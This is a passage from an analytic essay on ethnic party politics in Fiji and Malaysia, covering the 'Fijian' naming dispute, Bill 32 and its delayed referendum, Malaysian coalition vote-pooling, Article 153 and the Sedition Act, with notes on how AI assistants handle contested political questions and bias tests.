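In 2010, Bainimarama's government issued a decree replacing "Fijian" with "iTaukei" in laws about indigenous people, and its 2013 constitution made "Fijian" the common name of all citizens. The constitution also put every voter on a single roll, in a single national constituency. So soldiers have used force in the name of both indigenous rights and equal citizenship, and an assistant should not associate only one of these ideas with coups.

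A 2013 decree required each political party to have 5,000 members, spread across Fiji's four administrative divisions. Parties therefore had to recruit in every division, but not from every ethnic group. The constitution's free-speech protection also excludes ethnic hatred that incites harm. Neither rule stops a party from putting one group's interests first. The Social Democratic Liberal Party (SODELPA), which campaigns for indigenous land rights and the authority of chiefs, has won seats at every election since the decree.

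It is debatable whether SODELPA is an ethnic party in Chandra's sense. The party champions the iTaukei, but according to Fiji Sun's *SODELPA proposes 'Fiji Islander' for all citizens in Constitution review*, it also asked that the constitution recognise the contributions of Indo-Fijians, Rotumans, Chinese and others, and said it did not intend to exclude any community.

### Three elections on one roll

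| Election | FijiFirst | SODELPA | People's Alliance | National Federation Party (NFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 59.2%, 32 seats | 28.2%, 15 seats | – | 5.5%, 3 seats |
| 2018 | 50.0%, 27 seats | 39.9%, 21 seats | – | 7.4%, 3 seats |
| 2022 | 42.6%, 26 seats | 5.1%, 3 seats | 35.8%, 21 seats | 8.9%, 5 seats |

Bainimarama founded FijiFirst, which most observers believe won a large majority of Indo-Fijian votes. The party must also have won many iTaukei votes. If the ethnic makeup of voters in 2014 matched the 2007 census, and every voter who was not iTaukei chose FijiFirst, the party still needed 28% of iTaukei voters to reach its total. By the same calculation, it needed at least 12% of them in 2018. The calculation gives no minimum for 2022, because the other groups alone could have supplied the party's total.

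These are only lower limits, since official results no longer show how each ethnic group voted. When voters enrolled by ethnic group, the count in the communal seats gave exact figures. An assistant that gives a percentage for "the iTaukei vote" in 2022 should therefore say that it is an estimate.

Rabuka returned as prime minister after the 2022 election at the head of a new party, the People's Alliance. He governed in an unexpected alliance with SODELPA, which he had led in 2018, and the NFP, which has traditionally drawn most of its support from Indo-Fijians. In 2023 he publicly apologised for the 1987 coups. FijiFirst, the largest party in 2022, lost its registration in 2024, so an assistant relying on that election's results could point voters to a party that no longer exists.

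### What happened to the referendum

A commission that reviewed the 2013 constitution for Rabuka's government produced a draft that would keep "Fijian" for all citizens until the country reached a consensus. The government tabled its own bill, Bill 32, on 30 September 2026. Clause 6 keeps "Fijian" for all citizens and adds that indigenous Fijians "may be referred to as iTaukeinivanua o Viti" (Rabonu, 2026, *‘Fijian’ national identity to be retained in Constitution Amendment Bill*). If the bill becomes law, the new constitution is due to take effect on 31 March 2028.

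The bill needs the support of two-thirds of MPs, then a majority of those voting in a referendum. The 2013 constitution required three-quarters of MPs and three-quarters of all registered voters, but the Supreme Court lowered both thresholds in 2025. The attorney-general explained in Matairakula's *'Third reading does not make Bill a law'* (2026) that the bill would still need the president's assent after a referendum.

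On 2 October MPs passed the bill's second reading by 38 votes to 5, with nine abstentions and one MP not voting, according to fijivillage's *Constitution Bill passes second reading with required 35 votes* (2026). Two-thirds of 53 MPs is 35.3, so 35 votes would fall just short, and the figure of 36 in Naimatau's *36 votes needed for Constitution Bill* (2026) fits better.

The government then announced a referendum for 9 December, a date that depended on MPs passing the bill on 2 November (fijivillage, *National Referendum expected on 9th December*, 2026). MPs did not vote on the bill that day. They unanimously gave the committee studying it more time, and the final vote was set for the first four days of December (Naimatau, *Constitution Bill report delayed, vote set for December*, 2026). Rabuka later moved the vote again. On 30 November, MPs unanimously added sittings from 14 to 18 December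 to consider the bill (Naimatau, *Parl't approves extra week for Constitution Amendment Bill*, 2026).

So there will be no referendum on 9 December, and there may never be one on this bill. *Constitutional reform could pave way for historic referendum* (Nagatalevu, 2026) reports that in early December John Fatiaki, a member of the review commission, still described a referendum as only a possibility.

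The bill could easily fail. If three of its 38 supporters changed their minds and nobody replaced them, it would fall short of the 36 votes it needs. *Constitution vote hangs in balance* (Naimatau, 2026) reports that two governing parties, the NFP and SODELPA, have said they will not support it in its current form. Rabuka said the bill will die with this Parliament if MPs reject it (fijivillage, *Bill will die with current Parliament if rejected*, 2026).

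The deadlines for the general election have not changed. fijivillage's *Constitution Bill to be tabled in another parliament sitting* (2026) gives 24 December as the last day for issuing the writ, the order that starts an election, and 6 February 2027 as the last day for voting. Early in November, fijivillage's *Possibility of referendum and next general elections together in Feb 2027* (2026) reported that officials were considering holding the referendum and the election together. A referendum must take place 30 to 45 days after its writ, so if the president issued both writs on 24 December, Fiji could hold both votes on 6 February.

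An assistant could easily get the referendum date wrong, because a search may return the Fiji Government's *NATIONAL REFERENDUM SET FOR 9 DECEMBER 2026*, an official page with an obsolete date in its title. Giving the latest parliamentary decision and the date of that decision would serve a voter who asked when to vote better.

### Who wants which name

| Source of the proposal | Name for all citizens | Name for indigenous people |
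|---|---|---|
| 2013 constitution | Fijian | iTaukei |
| Bill 32 | Fijian | iTaukeinivanua o Viti (optional) |
| Fiji Labour Party | Fijian | No ethnic categories in official records |
| SODELPA | Fiji Islander | Fijian |
| Chiefs of Lau, an eastern island group | Fiji Islander | Fijian |

"Fiji Islander" was the common name for citizens after the 1997 constitution. The positions do not divide neatly into two camps. SODELPA and the chiefs want the same names, but the chiefs support the bill anyway. In Rabonu's *Lau chiefs propose ‘Fiji Islander’ as common nationality* (2026), the chiefs call the change "our proposal, and not our ultimatum". Inia Seruiratu, the indigenous opposition leader, and Chaudhry's Labour Party both want to keep a common national identity.

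Views don't simply follow ethnicity either. Nai's *Reserve 'Fijian' Name for iTaukei, says Nand* (2026) reports that Henry Nand, an Indo-Fijian descendant of indentured labourers, asked for "Fijian" to be reserved for the iTaukei. Samoa News' *Who is a 'Fijian'?* (2026) reports that submissions from Fijians of Indian descent staunchly favoured the shared name, but it also quotes Lenora Qereqeretabua, an indigenous MP and deputy speaker, who wrote "We are all Fijians".

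The alternatives to "Fijian" have their own problems. "iTaukei" can mean "owners" as well as "natives", which matters in a country where indigenous people own about 90% of the land and many Indo-Fijian farmers rent it. The bill's longer phrase means roughly "owners of the land of Fiji". *Remove 'iTaukei ni Vanua' name from draft, proposes villager* (Turner, 2026) reports that Waisake Rabulia objects to the phrase and thinks "iTaukei" already identifies his people well enough. "Indo-Fijian" is also odd if only indigenous people are Fijians.

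### "Who is a Fijian?"

The companies' rules assume that neutral words are available, and this question is a direct test of that assumption. An assistant could answer it in three ways:

| Answer | What it concedes | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Any citizen of Fiji." | To supporters of the common name, that the law settles the meaning | That many people reject the law's choice, and that older texts use the word differently |
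| "To iTaukei, an indigenous person. To Indo-Fijians, any citizen." | To supporters of the older meaning, that each people decides what to call itself | That people within each group disagree |
| "People disagree about this." | To supporters of the older meaning, that the question is still open | What a citizen should write on a form |

The legal answer is the most useful for practical questions, such as what nationality to put on a visa application. It would remain correct under Bill 32 unless MPs rewrite clause 6 as the Lau chiefs have asked. But it can make an assistant misread older documents. Before 2010, "Fijians own most of the land" meant that indigenous people owned most of it. Under today's legal meaning, the sentence suggests only that foreigners own little.

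An answer based on each group's own usage treats opinions as ethnic traits, even if it seems respectful, and would misrepresent the views of Nand, Seruiratu and Qereqeretabua. Guessing each user's ethnicity and choosing the meaning to match would be worse.

Describing the dispute follows OpenAI's advice on contested terms most closely, since the assistant can attribute each meaning to the people who use it. But if an Indo-Fijian teenager asks, "Am I Fijian?", a reply that opens with the disagreement may suggest that her place in the country is up for debate. The assistant should first give her the legal answer, which is clear.

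A better answer to the general question might read:

> By law, every citizen of Fiji is a Fijian, whatever their ethnicity. Before 2010, "Fijian" legally meant an indigenous person. The legal term for indigenous people is now "iTaukei". Some people want to restore the old meaning and call all citizens "Fiji Islanders". Others see the shared name as part of equal citizenship. Are you asking about nationality, ethnicity or something you have read?

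This reply still isn't neutral, because it puts the law first and supporters of the older meaning object to that law. The defence is that the assistant would follow the same rule if the law changed. If Parliament and voters restored "Fiji Islander", the reply would open with that name, and supporters of the present law would have to accept it as the starting point.

However, putting the law first would be a bad general rule. Successive governments in Myanmar have refused to use the name "Rohingya" for a people who call themselves that, and an assistant that adopted the official term would be helping to deny their identity. The rule is easier to defend in Fiji, where indigenous people can still call themselves Fijians, although others now share the name. The Lau chiefs would say that their whole complaint is about losing exclusive use of it.

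In short answers, an assistant can often avoid the problem by writing "iTaukei voters", "Indo-Fijian voters" or just "voters". It should not avoid "Fijian" everywhere, since that can also look like taking a side. If a user asks for a speech to "my fellow Fijians", the assistant should use those words.

### A people's name and a citizen's standing

The argument for restoring the older meaning starts from consent. The Lau chiefs say that a government took "Fijian" from indigenous people by decree in 2010 and gave it to all citizens in 2013, without asking indigenous people either time. In their words, "A matter determined without consent is not settled". They want nationality to unite all citizens while each community keeps its own ethnic name. SODELPA promises everyone the same rights and a shared civic name, so it denies that anyone would become a lesser citizen. The UN Declaration on the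 Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognizes their right to keep their own names for their communities.

Supporters of the common name argue that the ordinary word for a country's people should include all of them. Indo-Fijian families have lived in Fiji for four or five generations, and most have no other country. Chaudhry, in Fiji Sun's *Chaudhry*, says the name belongs to every citizen "by right of birth, upbringing, contribution and loyalty", and warns that ethnic labels in official documents would create second-class citizens. Fiji Sun's *Dialogue Fiji rejects return to 'Fiji Islander'* leaves room for ethnic identity, since a person can be iTaukei or Indo-Fijian by ethnicity and Fijian by nationality.

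Each side has a good reply to the other. Supporters of the common name can point out that consent matters for them too. A citizen who has been a Fijian all her life would lose that name if the law changed, and Fatiaki notes that none of Fiji's four constitutions, including the 1997 one that introduced "Fiji Islander", went to a referendum. Supporters of the older meaning can reply that equality requires a shared name but that it need not be "Fijian", and that sharing this name requires a concession only from indigenous people.

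An assistant should also choose a version of each argument that its supporters would recognise. Viliame Takayawa, a former general secretary of SODELPA, said that taking the word "Fijian" from indigenous people "is technically genocide" (Naimatau, *Takayawa says removing ‘Fijian’ erases indigenous history*, 2026). In international law, genocide means certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a group, and changing an official name is not one of them. An assistant can report the remark if a user asks about it, but should not use it as the main statement of the indigenous case when the Lau chiefs have made a much better one.

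These are different kinds of claim, one about a people's right to its name and the other about what the state owes each citizen. Neither belongs to a single party. Someone can believe that Bainimarama's government wronged indigenous people by taking the name, and also that it would be wrong now to take it back from other citizens. Both sides promise equal rights, so they agree on more than a debate between parties would suggest.

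Treating the dispute as a contest between parties would also distort how much attention each argument gets. SODELPA is the only party in the table that wants to restore the older meaning. An assistant that divided 600 words by vote share would have given SODELPA's argument 239 words after the 2018 election and 31 after the 2022 election. But SODELPA's vote fell largely because Rabuka took many of its supporters to a new party, and there is no reason to think that most of them stopped caring about the name.

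Even a party's own position can be hard to establish. In mid-November 2026, a fijivillage headline attributed to SODELPA a proposal that iTaukei should own all land in Fiji. Another headline soon reported that the party had apologised and said the statement was the personal opinion of two people. An assistant that read only the earlier headline would attribute to SODELPA a proposal it had disowned.

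A referendum might not settle the dispute over the name either. The Great Council of Chiefs reported that 94% of its iTaukei respondents supported the proposed constitutional changes, according to a headline on fijivillage. But the bill also covers other subjects, including the courts and the role of chiefs, and it keeps "Fijian" for everyone. The Lau chiefs support the bill but disagree with clause 6. Election officials may put several questions on one ballot paper. If they ask only about the whole bill, an assistant should not report the result as a vote for or against the common name.

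## Malaysia: several parties within one group, and laws that limit discussion

Malaysian law restricts arguments against one of the constitution's main ethnic provisions, whereas in Fiji an assistant can describe every side of the argument over a name. The sides are also harder to identify in Malaysia, because several parties compete for the votes of the Malays, the largest ethnic group. Malays and other indigenous peoples, together known as bumiputera, make up about 70% of citizens, while about 23% are Chinese and just under 7% are Indian.

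### How the old alliance exchanged votes

The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the Malayan Chinese Association (MCA) and the Malayan Indian Congress (MIC), each a party for one ethnic group, led the country to independence in 1957. They fought elections together as the Alliance and divided the constituencies between them. Each party asked its supporters to vote for the Alliance candidate, whichever party that candidate came from. In the 1955 election, more than 80% of voters were Malay, but 17 of the Alliance's 52 candidates came from the MCA and MIC. The Alliance won 51 seats.

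Suppose a constituency is 60% Malay and 40% Chinese. UMNO wins 45% of the Malay vote and its Islamist rival, PAS, wins 55%, so UMNO trails by 27% of the total vote to 33%. If three-quarters of the Chinese voters follow the MCA's advice and vote for UMNO, it gains another 30 points and wins easily. Its member of parliament then has a good reason not to frighten Chinese voters. MCA candidates depended on Malay voters in the same way.

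Under this arrangement, each partner could be accused of selling out its own ethnic group. Breen (2020), in *Federal and Political Party Reforms in Asia*, cites Horowitz's argument that a deeply divided society has room for only one multi-ethnic alliance, because the alliance's rivals have little choice but to make ethnic appeals. Breen disagrees, and points to Asian countries where more than one multi-ethnic party can compete for power.

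In the election of 10 May 1969, the Alliance kept its majority but won less than half the vote. Opposition supporters celebrated in Kuala Lumpur, UMNO supporters gathered for a counter-rally, and on 13 May rioters began killing people. The official count was 196 dead, most of them Chinese, but other estimates are much higher.

The government suspended Parliament until 1971. It then greatly expanded preferences for bumiputera in education, jobs and business, and restricted debate about the constitution's ethnic provisions. It also enlarged the Alliance into Barisan Nasional (BN), the National Front, which governed until 2018.

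### Who competes for whose votes

| Party | How it presents itself | Coalition in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMNO | Defender of the Malays | BN | In the federal government, but allied with PAS in state elections |
| PAS | Islamist | Perikatan Nasional (PN) | Leads the federal opposition |
| Bersatu | Defender of the Malays | PN | PAS cut ties with it in June 2026 |
| Democratic Action Party (DAP) | Multi-ethnic | Pakatan Harapan (PH) | In the federal government |
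| People's Justice Party (PKR) | Multi-ethnic | PH | Leads the federal government under Anwar Ibrahim |

The DAP and PKR are both multi-ethnic parties by Chandra's definition, which Breen adopts, although they draw support from different groups. The Lowy Institute describes the DAP as a multi-ethnic party that Chinese Malaysians have tended to support. An assistant needs to mention both points, because "multi-ethnic" alone doesn't explain why many Malays see the DAP differently.

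### How each group voted in 2022

Official results do not show how each ethnic group voted. In *GE15 ethnic voting analysis* (2023), the political scientist Bridget Welsh estimated this from results at more than 7,700 polling points. The figures below come from the parts of that series on Malay, Chinese and Indian voters.

| Group in Peninsular Malaysia | PH | PN | BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 13% | 54% | 32% |
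| Chinese | 95% | 5% at most | 5% at most |
| Indian | 81% | About 0% | 16% |

Huber's formula gives an electoral distance of about 0.7 between Malays and Chinese, close to the 0.75 between groups A and B in the invented country. The distance between Chinese and Indians is less than 0.2.

Welsh puts Chinese voters at 28% of the peninsula's electorate. If 63% were Malay and 9% Indian, and all groups voted at the same rate, about 63% of PH's voters would be Chinese and a fifth Malay, while nearly all of PN's would be Malay. Even so, a guess that a Malay voter chose PN would be wrong nearly half the time.

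Welsh used ecological inference, a method that estimates individual behaviour from group totals. Suppose PN wins 48% at a polling station that is 80% Malay and 24% at one that is 40% Malay. The simplest explanation is that 60% of Malays at both stations voted for PN and nobody else did. But the second total would be the same if PN had won only 50% of the Malays there and nearly 7% of everyone else. Data from thousands of polling stations narrow the possibilities, but the method still has to assume something about how the votes of Malays in mixed areas compare with those of Malays elsewhere.

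That assumption can exaggerate division. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) tested such methods on data where the true answer is known, and found that all of them tend to overestimate racial polarisation. Welsh warns readers to treat the figures as trends, not exact numbers. The figures also exclude the quarter of voters who did not vote.

Other estimates are similar. Welsh, in *A divided electorate*, used cruder data from whole constituencies and put PH's share of the Malay vote at 11%. Loh (2022), in *Ahead of GE15, Pakatan share of Malay support in peninsula down three-fold*, reports that a survey by the Merdeka Centre, a Malaysian polling firm, put it at 10.2% before the election. But nearly 35% of Malays were undecided, and PH had about 16% of those who named a choice. The survey also left no more than about 19% for PN and everyone else, so PN must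 have won over many undecided Malays or had supporters who did not tell the pollsters.

A single national figure also hides large differences between states and between elections. PH won an estimated 23% of Malays in Selangor and 3% in Terengganu. Indian support for PH was 41% in Johor's state election earlier in 2022 and had roughly doubled by the general election. Malaysiakini estimated that Indian support for the parties in the new federal government fell by 12 to 21 percentage points in three states that voted in 2023.

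### UMNO on both sides

No coalition won a majority in 2022. PH formed a government with BN, its longtime rival, and parties from Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo.

Pepinsky (2022), in *GE15 in Malaysia*, thought a pact between BN and PN was more natural and made "perfect sense", because PH did well where Malays were a minority, while BN and PN competed where Malays were the majority. By 2026, BN and PN had such a pact in state elections, and they won Johor in July and Negeri Sembilan in August. Azmi (2026), in *Malaysia’s BN and ally PN declare victory in Melaka state polls*, reports that they took 24 of Melaka's 28 seats on 14 November, while PH took four. BN alone won 21 of the 24, according to AsiaOne's *Setback for Anwar's coalition as BN-PN sweeps 24 of 28 seats* (2026).

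UMNO has stayed in Anwar's federal government. In July it promised that the government would last until Parliament was dissolved (Nizam, 2026, *UMNO jamin Kerajaan Perpaduan kekal hingga Parlimen dibubarkan*). By September UMNO's president, who is also deputy prime minister, wanted an election "the earlier the better". Anwar had the support of 150 MPs and needed 110 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia GE16*). BN had 30 of them, so the government could survive if BN left.

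Under the new pact, the coalitions also exchange votes, but mainly those of Malays. Kamarulzaman (2026), in *All you need to know about Malacca polls results*, found that BN and PN supporters in Melaka voted for each other's candidates almost without exception. If the two coalitions could combine their 2022 shares of the Malay vote, they would have 86% of it. In the constituency that is 60% Malay, that is nearly 52% of all votes, so their candidate could win without any Chinese support. An UMNO candidate there would therefore have much less reason to reassure Chinese voters than under the old exchange.

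These alliances may not last. Yusof (2026), in *Malaysia’s fight for Malay votes becomes a multiparty scrum*, counted five parties competing for about 13 million Malay votes after a former minister launched a new one in June. PAS had just cut ties with Bersatu, its main partner in PN (Yusof, 2026, *Malaysia’s opposition bloc in turmoil as PAS cuts ties with Bersatu*). On 20 November, CNA reported that BN had not yet committed to any pact for the general election (*Ahead of Malaysia’s next general election, BN reminds PN*, 2026). That election is due by early 2028, and Anwar has suggested a date around National Day, 31 August 2027 (The Star, 2026, *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar*).

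### Three balanced answers to one question

In their tests, the companies assume that politics has two sides. For a user's question such as "What should change in Malaysia's schools?", a tester can choose the two sides in several ways, and each choice produces a different answer.

| Pair of sides | One half of the answer | Other half | What the pair hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and opposition | The government's reforms and spending | Criticism of its record, and PN's promises | UMNO and the DAP share a government but disagree about ethnic preferences |
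| Malay and non-Malay | Keep reserved places for bumiputera, and strengthen Malay as the common language | Admit students on merit, and accept the certificate of Chinese private schools | Malays disagree with one another, and many indigenous people in Borneo are not Malay |
| Religious and secular | Teach more Islam | Keep religion out of most lessons | Many non-Muslims are religious, and PH includes Amanah, a mainly Muslim party |

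Each answer could give its two sides equal space and equally good arguments, and a grader could pass all three. But a Chinese parent who wants her daughter's certificate recognised would find her concern only in the second answer, and a Malay parent who wants better science teaching might not find his in any of them. The second answer also presents opinions as ethnic traits, and the first treats UMNO and PAS as opposing sides just after they won three state elections together.

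A user in Sabah or Sarawak fits none of the pairs well. In 2022, Sarawak's governing coalition won an estimated 78% of Malay and Melanau voters there, so PN's strength among Malays on the peninsula isn't a good guide to Sarawak. A researcher quoted by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, divides Malaysia's constituencies into four "arenas": Borneo, the north-east of the peninsula, the peninsula's other mainly Malay seats, and its diverse seats.

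An assistant should begin with the disagreements about schools, then explain who holds which view. There may be four positions on language and two on funding. For a question about an election, it can compare the candidates. If the user asks for "both sides", the assistant should say which two it has chosen, because the answer depends largely on that choice.

### How competition can move the middle

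Users also ask for the moderate view or the middle ground. If an assistant answers with the midpoint between the parties, its answer can become harsher on other groups when parties compete for one group's votes by taking more extreme positions.

Suppose three parties disagree about the share of scholarships to reserve for the largest ethnic group. A small multi-ethnic party wants 20%, a larger one wants 30%, and the group's own party wants 60%. The middle position is 30%. Two new parties then break away to compete for the same group's votes, asking for 75% and 80%, and the old party moves to 70% to keep up. The five positions are now 20%, 30%, 70%, 75% and 80%, so the middle is 70%. If the middle position is treated as the "moderate" answer, the share of scholarships open to students from other groups falls from 70% to 30%, even if no voter has changed their mind.

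Weighting the parties by votes only partly helps. If the largest group's parties together win 55% of the vote, the middle voter supports one of them throughout, and the middle moves from 60% to 70%. Weighting avoids counting a view more heavily because several parties hold it, but the middle still shifts when the old party moves towards its rivals.

The political scientist Syaza Shukri told Yusof that, apart from the logos and personalities, "there is not much difference" between Malaysia's five Malay parties. If an assistant summarises all five and then the DAP and PKR, it may count one view several times and present it as the view of most parties.

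Welsh's account of UMNO also fits the theory of outbidding. UMNO led ethnic and religious attacks on PH after losing power in 2018, but PAS and Bersatu gained most from them in 2022. Syaza believes the "narrative of threats and challenges to Malay-Muslim rights" also helped BN and PN in Melaka.

Mixed constituencies used to discourage parties from frightening minorities, because doing so could lose them those seats. That pressure may be weakening. Kamarulzaman and Lee (2026), in *BN-PN tsunami could push Harapan to worst GE outcome since 2008*, projected that BN and PN could win federal power without support from Borneo. The projection is uncertain because it is based on state elections, but it gives politicians a reason to think they can govern with few minority votes.

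An assistant can describe the range of positions and say which parties changed theirs and when. It should not call a position moderate just because other parties have taken more extreme ones.

### What Article 153 and the Sedition Act restrict

Article 153 of the constitution makes the king responsible for safeguarding the "special position" of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, and the "legitimate interests" of other communities. It allows the government to reserve a reasonable proportion of federal public-service posts, scholarships, places in education and business licences for the Malays and these natives, but not to take away a post or licence that someone already has. The commission that drafted the constitution wanted a review after 15 years, but the final text set no time limit.

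Malaysians often use "Article 153" to refer to every policy that favours bumiputera, including discounts on new houses, which the article doesn't mention. An assistant should distinguish the article from these policies, partly because the law treats criticism of the article differently from criticism of the policies.

The Sedition Act dates from British rule in 1948. After the 1969 riots, the government extended it to cover questioning the constitution's provisions on citizenship, the Malay language and the rulers' sovereignty, as well as Article 153. People may still criticise how the government carries out these provisions, so "Scholarships should reach more poor villages" is much safer to say than "There should be no reserved scholarships." A first offence can bring up to three years in prison, and under the text of the Act the speaker's intention is irrelevant.

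Ministers, police and regulators use a wider official label, "3R" (race, religion and royalty), for subjects on which they warn politicians and remove online posts. Officials enforce it through the Sedition Act, the Penal Code and communications law rather than through one dedicated law. Race and religion also overlap, because the constitution defines a Malay partly as someone who professes Islam.

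### "Should Article 153 be abolished?"

A neutral answer needs the case for keeping the article, the case for abolishing it and the option of changing how the government applies it. It might read:

> Article 153 protects the special position of Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, and the legitimate interests of other communities. Supporters say it corrects disadvantages left by colonial rule and was part of the bargain that gave many non-Malays citizenship. Opponents say citizens should have equal rights and the state should help people according to need. Others would keep the article but direct more help to poorer people. Abolishing it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament and the consent of the Malay rulers. Sharing this in Malaysia could be legally risky, because the Sedition Act restricts questioning the article itself, though it allows criticism of how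 the government applies it.

It is uncertain whether a Malaysian court would treat this neutral summary as questioning the article. The Act covers publishing and distributing seditious material, and even possessing it without a lawful excuse. The user may therefore be at greater risk than a company abroad, so the answer should include the warning. Writing a speech that calls for abolition would be riskier than summarising the debate.

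If a company concludes that the law requires it to leave out the case for abolition, the assistant should disclose the gap, as OpenAI's rules require. This creates a new problem, because the case for keeping the article remains legal. An assistant that gives that case in full and notes a gap on the other side is open about the limit, but its answer is one-sided. A better answer might read:

> Malaysian law restricts questioning Article 153 itself, so I can't set out the arguments for abolishing it here. Rather than give you only one side, I'll explain what the article says, how it came about, and the arguments for and against how the government applies it.

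This withholds some lawful arguments, which is a real drawback. If the user then asks for the case for keeping the article, the assistant should provide it and repeat that it cannot provide the opposing case.

Refusing to discuss the subject would be worse, since much of the discussion is legal. Leaving out the case for abolition without saying so would be worst, because the user might conclude that nobody makes it. The company should also apply the restriction only where the law requires it, since a question in Malay may come from Singapore or London.

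A paired-prompt test would not distinguish obeying the legal restriction from bias against non-Malays. If one prompt asks for an essay in favour of Article 153 and the other for an essay against it, an assistant that obeys the restriction fails the pair, as a biased one would. Testers could run the pair both with and without the restriction. A difference comes from the law if it appears only with the restriction, and from the model if it appears in both runs.

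### Reasons for the limits and against them

Defenders of the limits cite the 1969 riots as evidence that campaigns against another group's constitutional position can lead to killing. They argue that a country can debate policy without reopening its founding bargain. The limits also protect minorities. The same paragraph of the law covers both Article 153 and the citizenship rules, so a politician who says that Chinese Malaysians should lose their citizenship also risks prosecution.

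Critics reply that the Sedition Act is vague and gives the government too much power over its opponents. Prosecutors brought nine sedition charges against the cartoonist Zunar in 2015 and later dropped them. They have also used the Act against Malay politicians, charging a PAS chief minister in 2023 and the president of Bersatu in 2024 over remarks about royalty. Before winning the 2018 election, PH promised to repeal the Act, but it did not. In 2023 the government said it would narrow the Act to remarks about the monarchy. An assistant should check whether that change has taken effect before it warns anyone about Article 153.

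The limits on discussing the constitution may also fail at their main purpose, which is to keep ethnic fear out of politics. They stop a politician from attacking Article 153, but not from claiming that it is under attack, and that claim is useful to parties competing for Malay votes. A politician can make the claim freely, but a rival who wants to answer it has to be careful because the answer involves discussing the article itself. The heavily ethnic campaign that Welsh describes took place with the Sedition Act in force. This weakens the claim that the limits work, though the campaign might have been worse without the Act.

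### Rules for AI in Malaysia

Malaysia does not appear to have a rule specifically on how AI systems discuss race, religion or royalty. The science ministry's 2024 AI guidelines are voluntary and set out seven general principles, including fairness and transparency. In 2025 the government said it was preparing an AI law.

General laws on speech matter more for now. In 2023 the communications regulator threatened to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook, for failing to remove posts about race, religion and royalty, among other content. The Online Safety Act, in force since January 2026, treats material that may promote hostility among the public as harmful. It was designed for online platforms, so it applies less clearly to a private conversation with an assistant than to an assistant's reply that someone posts online.

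Malaysian companies have also built their own models. YTL AI Labs launched ILMU in 2025 as a model made for Malaysia's languages and culture, and Zetrix AI launched NurAI, which it describes as aligned with Islamic law. Users cannot learn from these descriptions whether a model will explain the case against Article 153, or whether it refuses because of the law or because the company is cautious. They would be able to tell the difference if companies published a short list of restricted subjects with the legal reason for each.

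## Recognising groups or ignoring them: what constitutions and broadcasters have tried

Malaysia's constitution names the groups it protects, while Fiji's puts every voter on one roll and reserves no seats for any ethnic group. Scholars have argued for decades about whether a divided country should guarantee each ethnic group a place in government or give politicians reasons to seek votes outside their own group. Broadcasters face a smaller version of this choice at every election, and so does an assistant when it decides whether to mention ethnicity in an answer.

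### Lijphart and Horowitz

The political scientist Arend Lijphart is the best-known advocate of the power-sharing approach, and Horowitz of the integration approach. Despite their long dispute, neither proposes to ignore ethnicity. Horowitz points out that both camps expect parties in a severely divided society to represent ethnic groups, and that both want those groups to share power.

| Premise | Power-sharing approach | Integration approach |
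|---|---|---|
| How people vote | They stay with their own group's party | Some will support a moderate from another group |
| Who compromises, and when | Leaders of all the main groups, after the election | Moderates only, before the election |
| What protects a minority | A veto and a guaranteed share of power | Majority politicians need its votes |
| What tends to go wrong | Deadlock | The majority changes the rules |

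Lijphart argues that if votes don't move between groups, elections alone will never bring a permanent minority into office, so the groups' leaders must agree to govern together. Lijphart (1998) lists four elements of power-sharing: a joint government, a minority veto, proportional shares of seats and posts, and self-government for each group in matters such as schooling. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (Lijphart, 2004) gives more detailed advice, including proportional representation, rules that require the cabinet to share power, publicly funded schools for religious groups, and little or no use of referendums, which let a majority decide alone.

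Horowitz doubts that leaders who owe their seats entirely to their own group will compromise once they are in a cabinet together. He wants them to need other groups' votes to get elected. His main example is Malaysia's old Alliance. Another is Nigeria's rule, dating from the late 1970s, that a winning presidential candidate must have support spread across two-thirds of the states. Indonesia and Kenya later adopted versions of this rule.

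### Does recognition harden groups?

The main objection to power-sharing is that it makes permanent the divisions it was meant to manage. If a constitution reserves a post for group B, a politician who wants it must belong to B and gains little from appealing to anyone else. Each group can also block the others. Of the five most complete power-sharing systems that Horowitz considers, the Greek Cypriot majority ended one within three years, and the other four (Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi and Northern Ireland) have suffered some degree of stalemate. The Netherlands and Austria did outgrow their arrangements, but they were divided by religion and class, which people can leave more easily than an ethnic group.

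Lijphart offers a partial answer by recommending that the cabinet's make-up be prescribed "in ethnic or partisan terms". If a constitution guarantees cabinet seats to any party above a certain size, nobody has to draw up a list of groups, and a new party that draws support from several groups can claim its share.

The evidence on recognition is more favourable than the objection suggests. In *Diversity, Violence, and Recognition*, Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii compared constitutions and settlements that followed conflicts since 1990, and studied Burundi, Rwanda and Ethiopia in depth. About 40% of the cases adopted recognition, meaning that state institutions refer explicitly to ethnic groups. Recognition was much more common when the country's leader came from the largest group, and in those cases peace held better with it than without it. Under leaders from a minority, it made peace neither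 more nor less likely. According to an Oxford University Press article on the book (2020), recognition can assure a group that it has a place in the state, but it can also license politicians to mobilise along ethnic lines.

Leaders choose whether to recognise groups, so part of the difference may come from the kind of leader who is willing to do so. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that naming groups is always more dangerous than ignoring them.

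Ignoring groups isn't automatically neutral either. Rwanda's government, whose leaders come largely from the Tutsi minority, discourages people from identifying as Hutu or Tutsi, which also makes it hard to ask how many Tutsi hold senior posts. Majorities can benefit from ignoring groups too. Horowitz observes that they tend to prefer either plain majority rule or a "civic" system that mentions no groups, because they expect to dominate both.

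Few countries have tried either remedy for long. Horowitz counts 78 countries with at least one serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted any form of power-sharing between groups, even when integration measures are counted. Nine of those arrangements, including Suriname's, lasted more than five years. Guyana has never had one, although *Examining Lijphart's favourable factors for consociational democracy* (2013) found that it had most of the nine conditions that Lijphart thought would help. Favourable conditions are evidently not enough when the party in office would have to give something up.

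### Do ranked votes produce moderates?

The best-known tool of the integration approach is preferential voting, in which voters rank candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. A politician who hopes for second-choice votes from another group has a reason not to insult it.

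Suppose groups A and B make up 60% and 40% of a constituency, and each has a moderate and a hardline candidate. The result then depends on where votes for the weakest candidate, the B moderate, go next.

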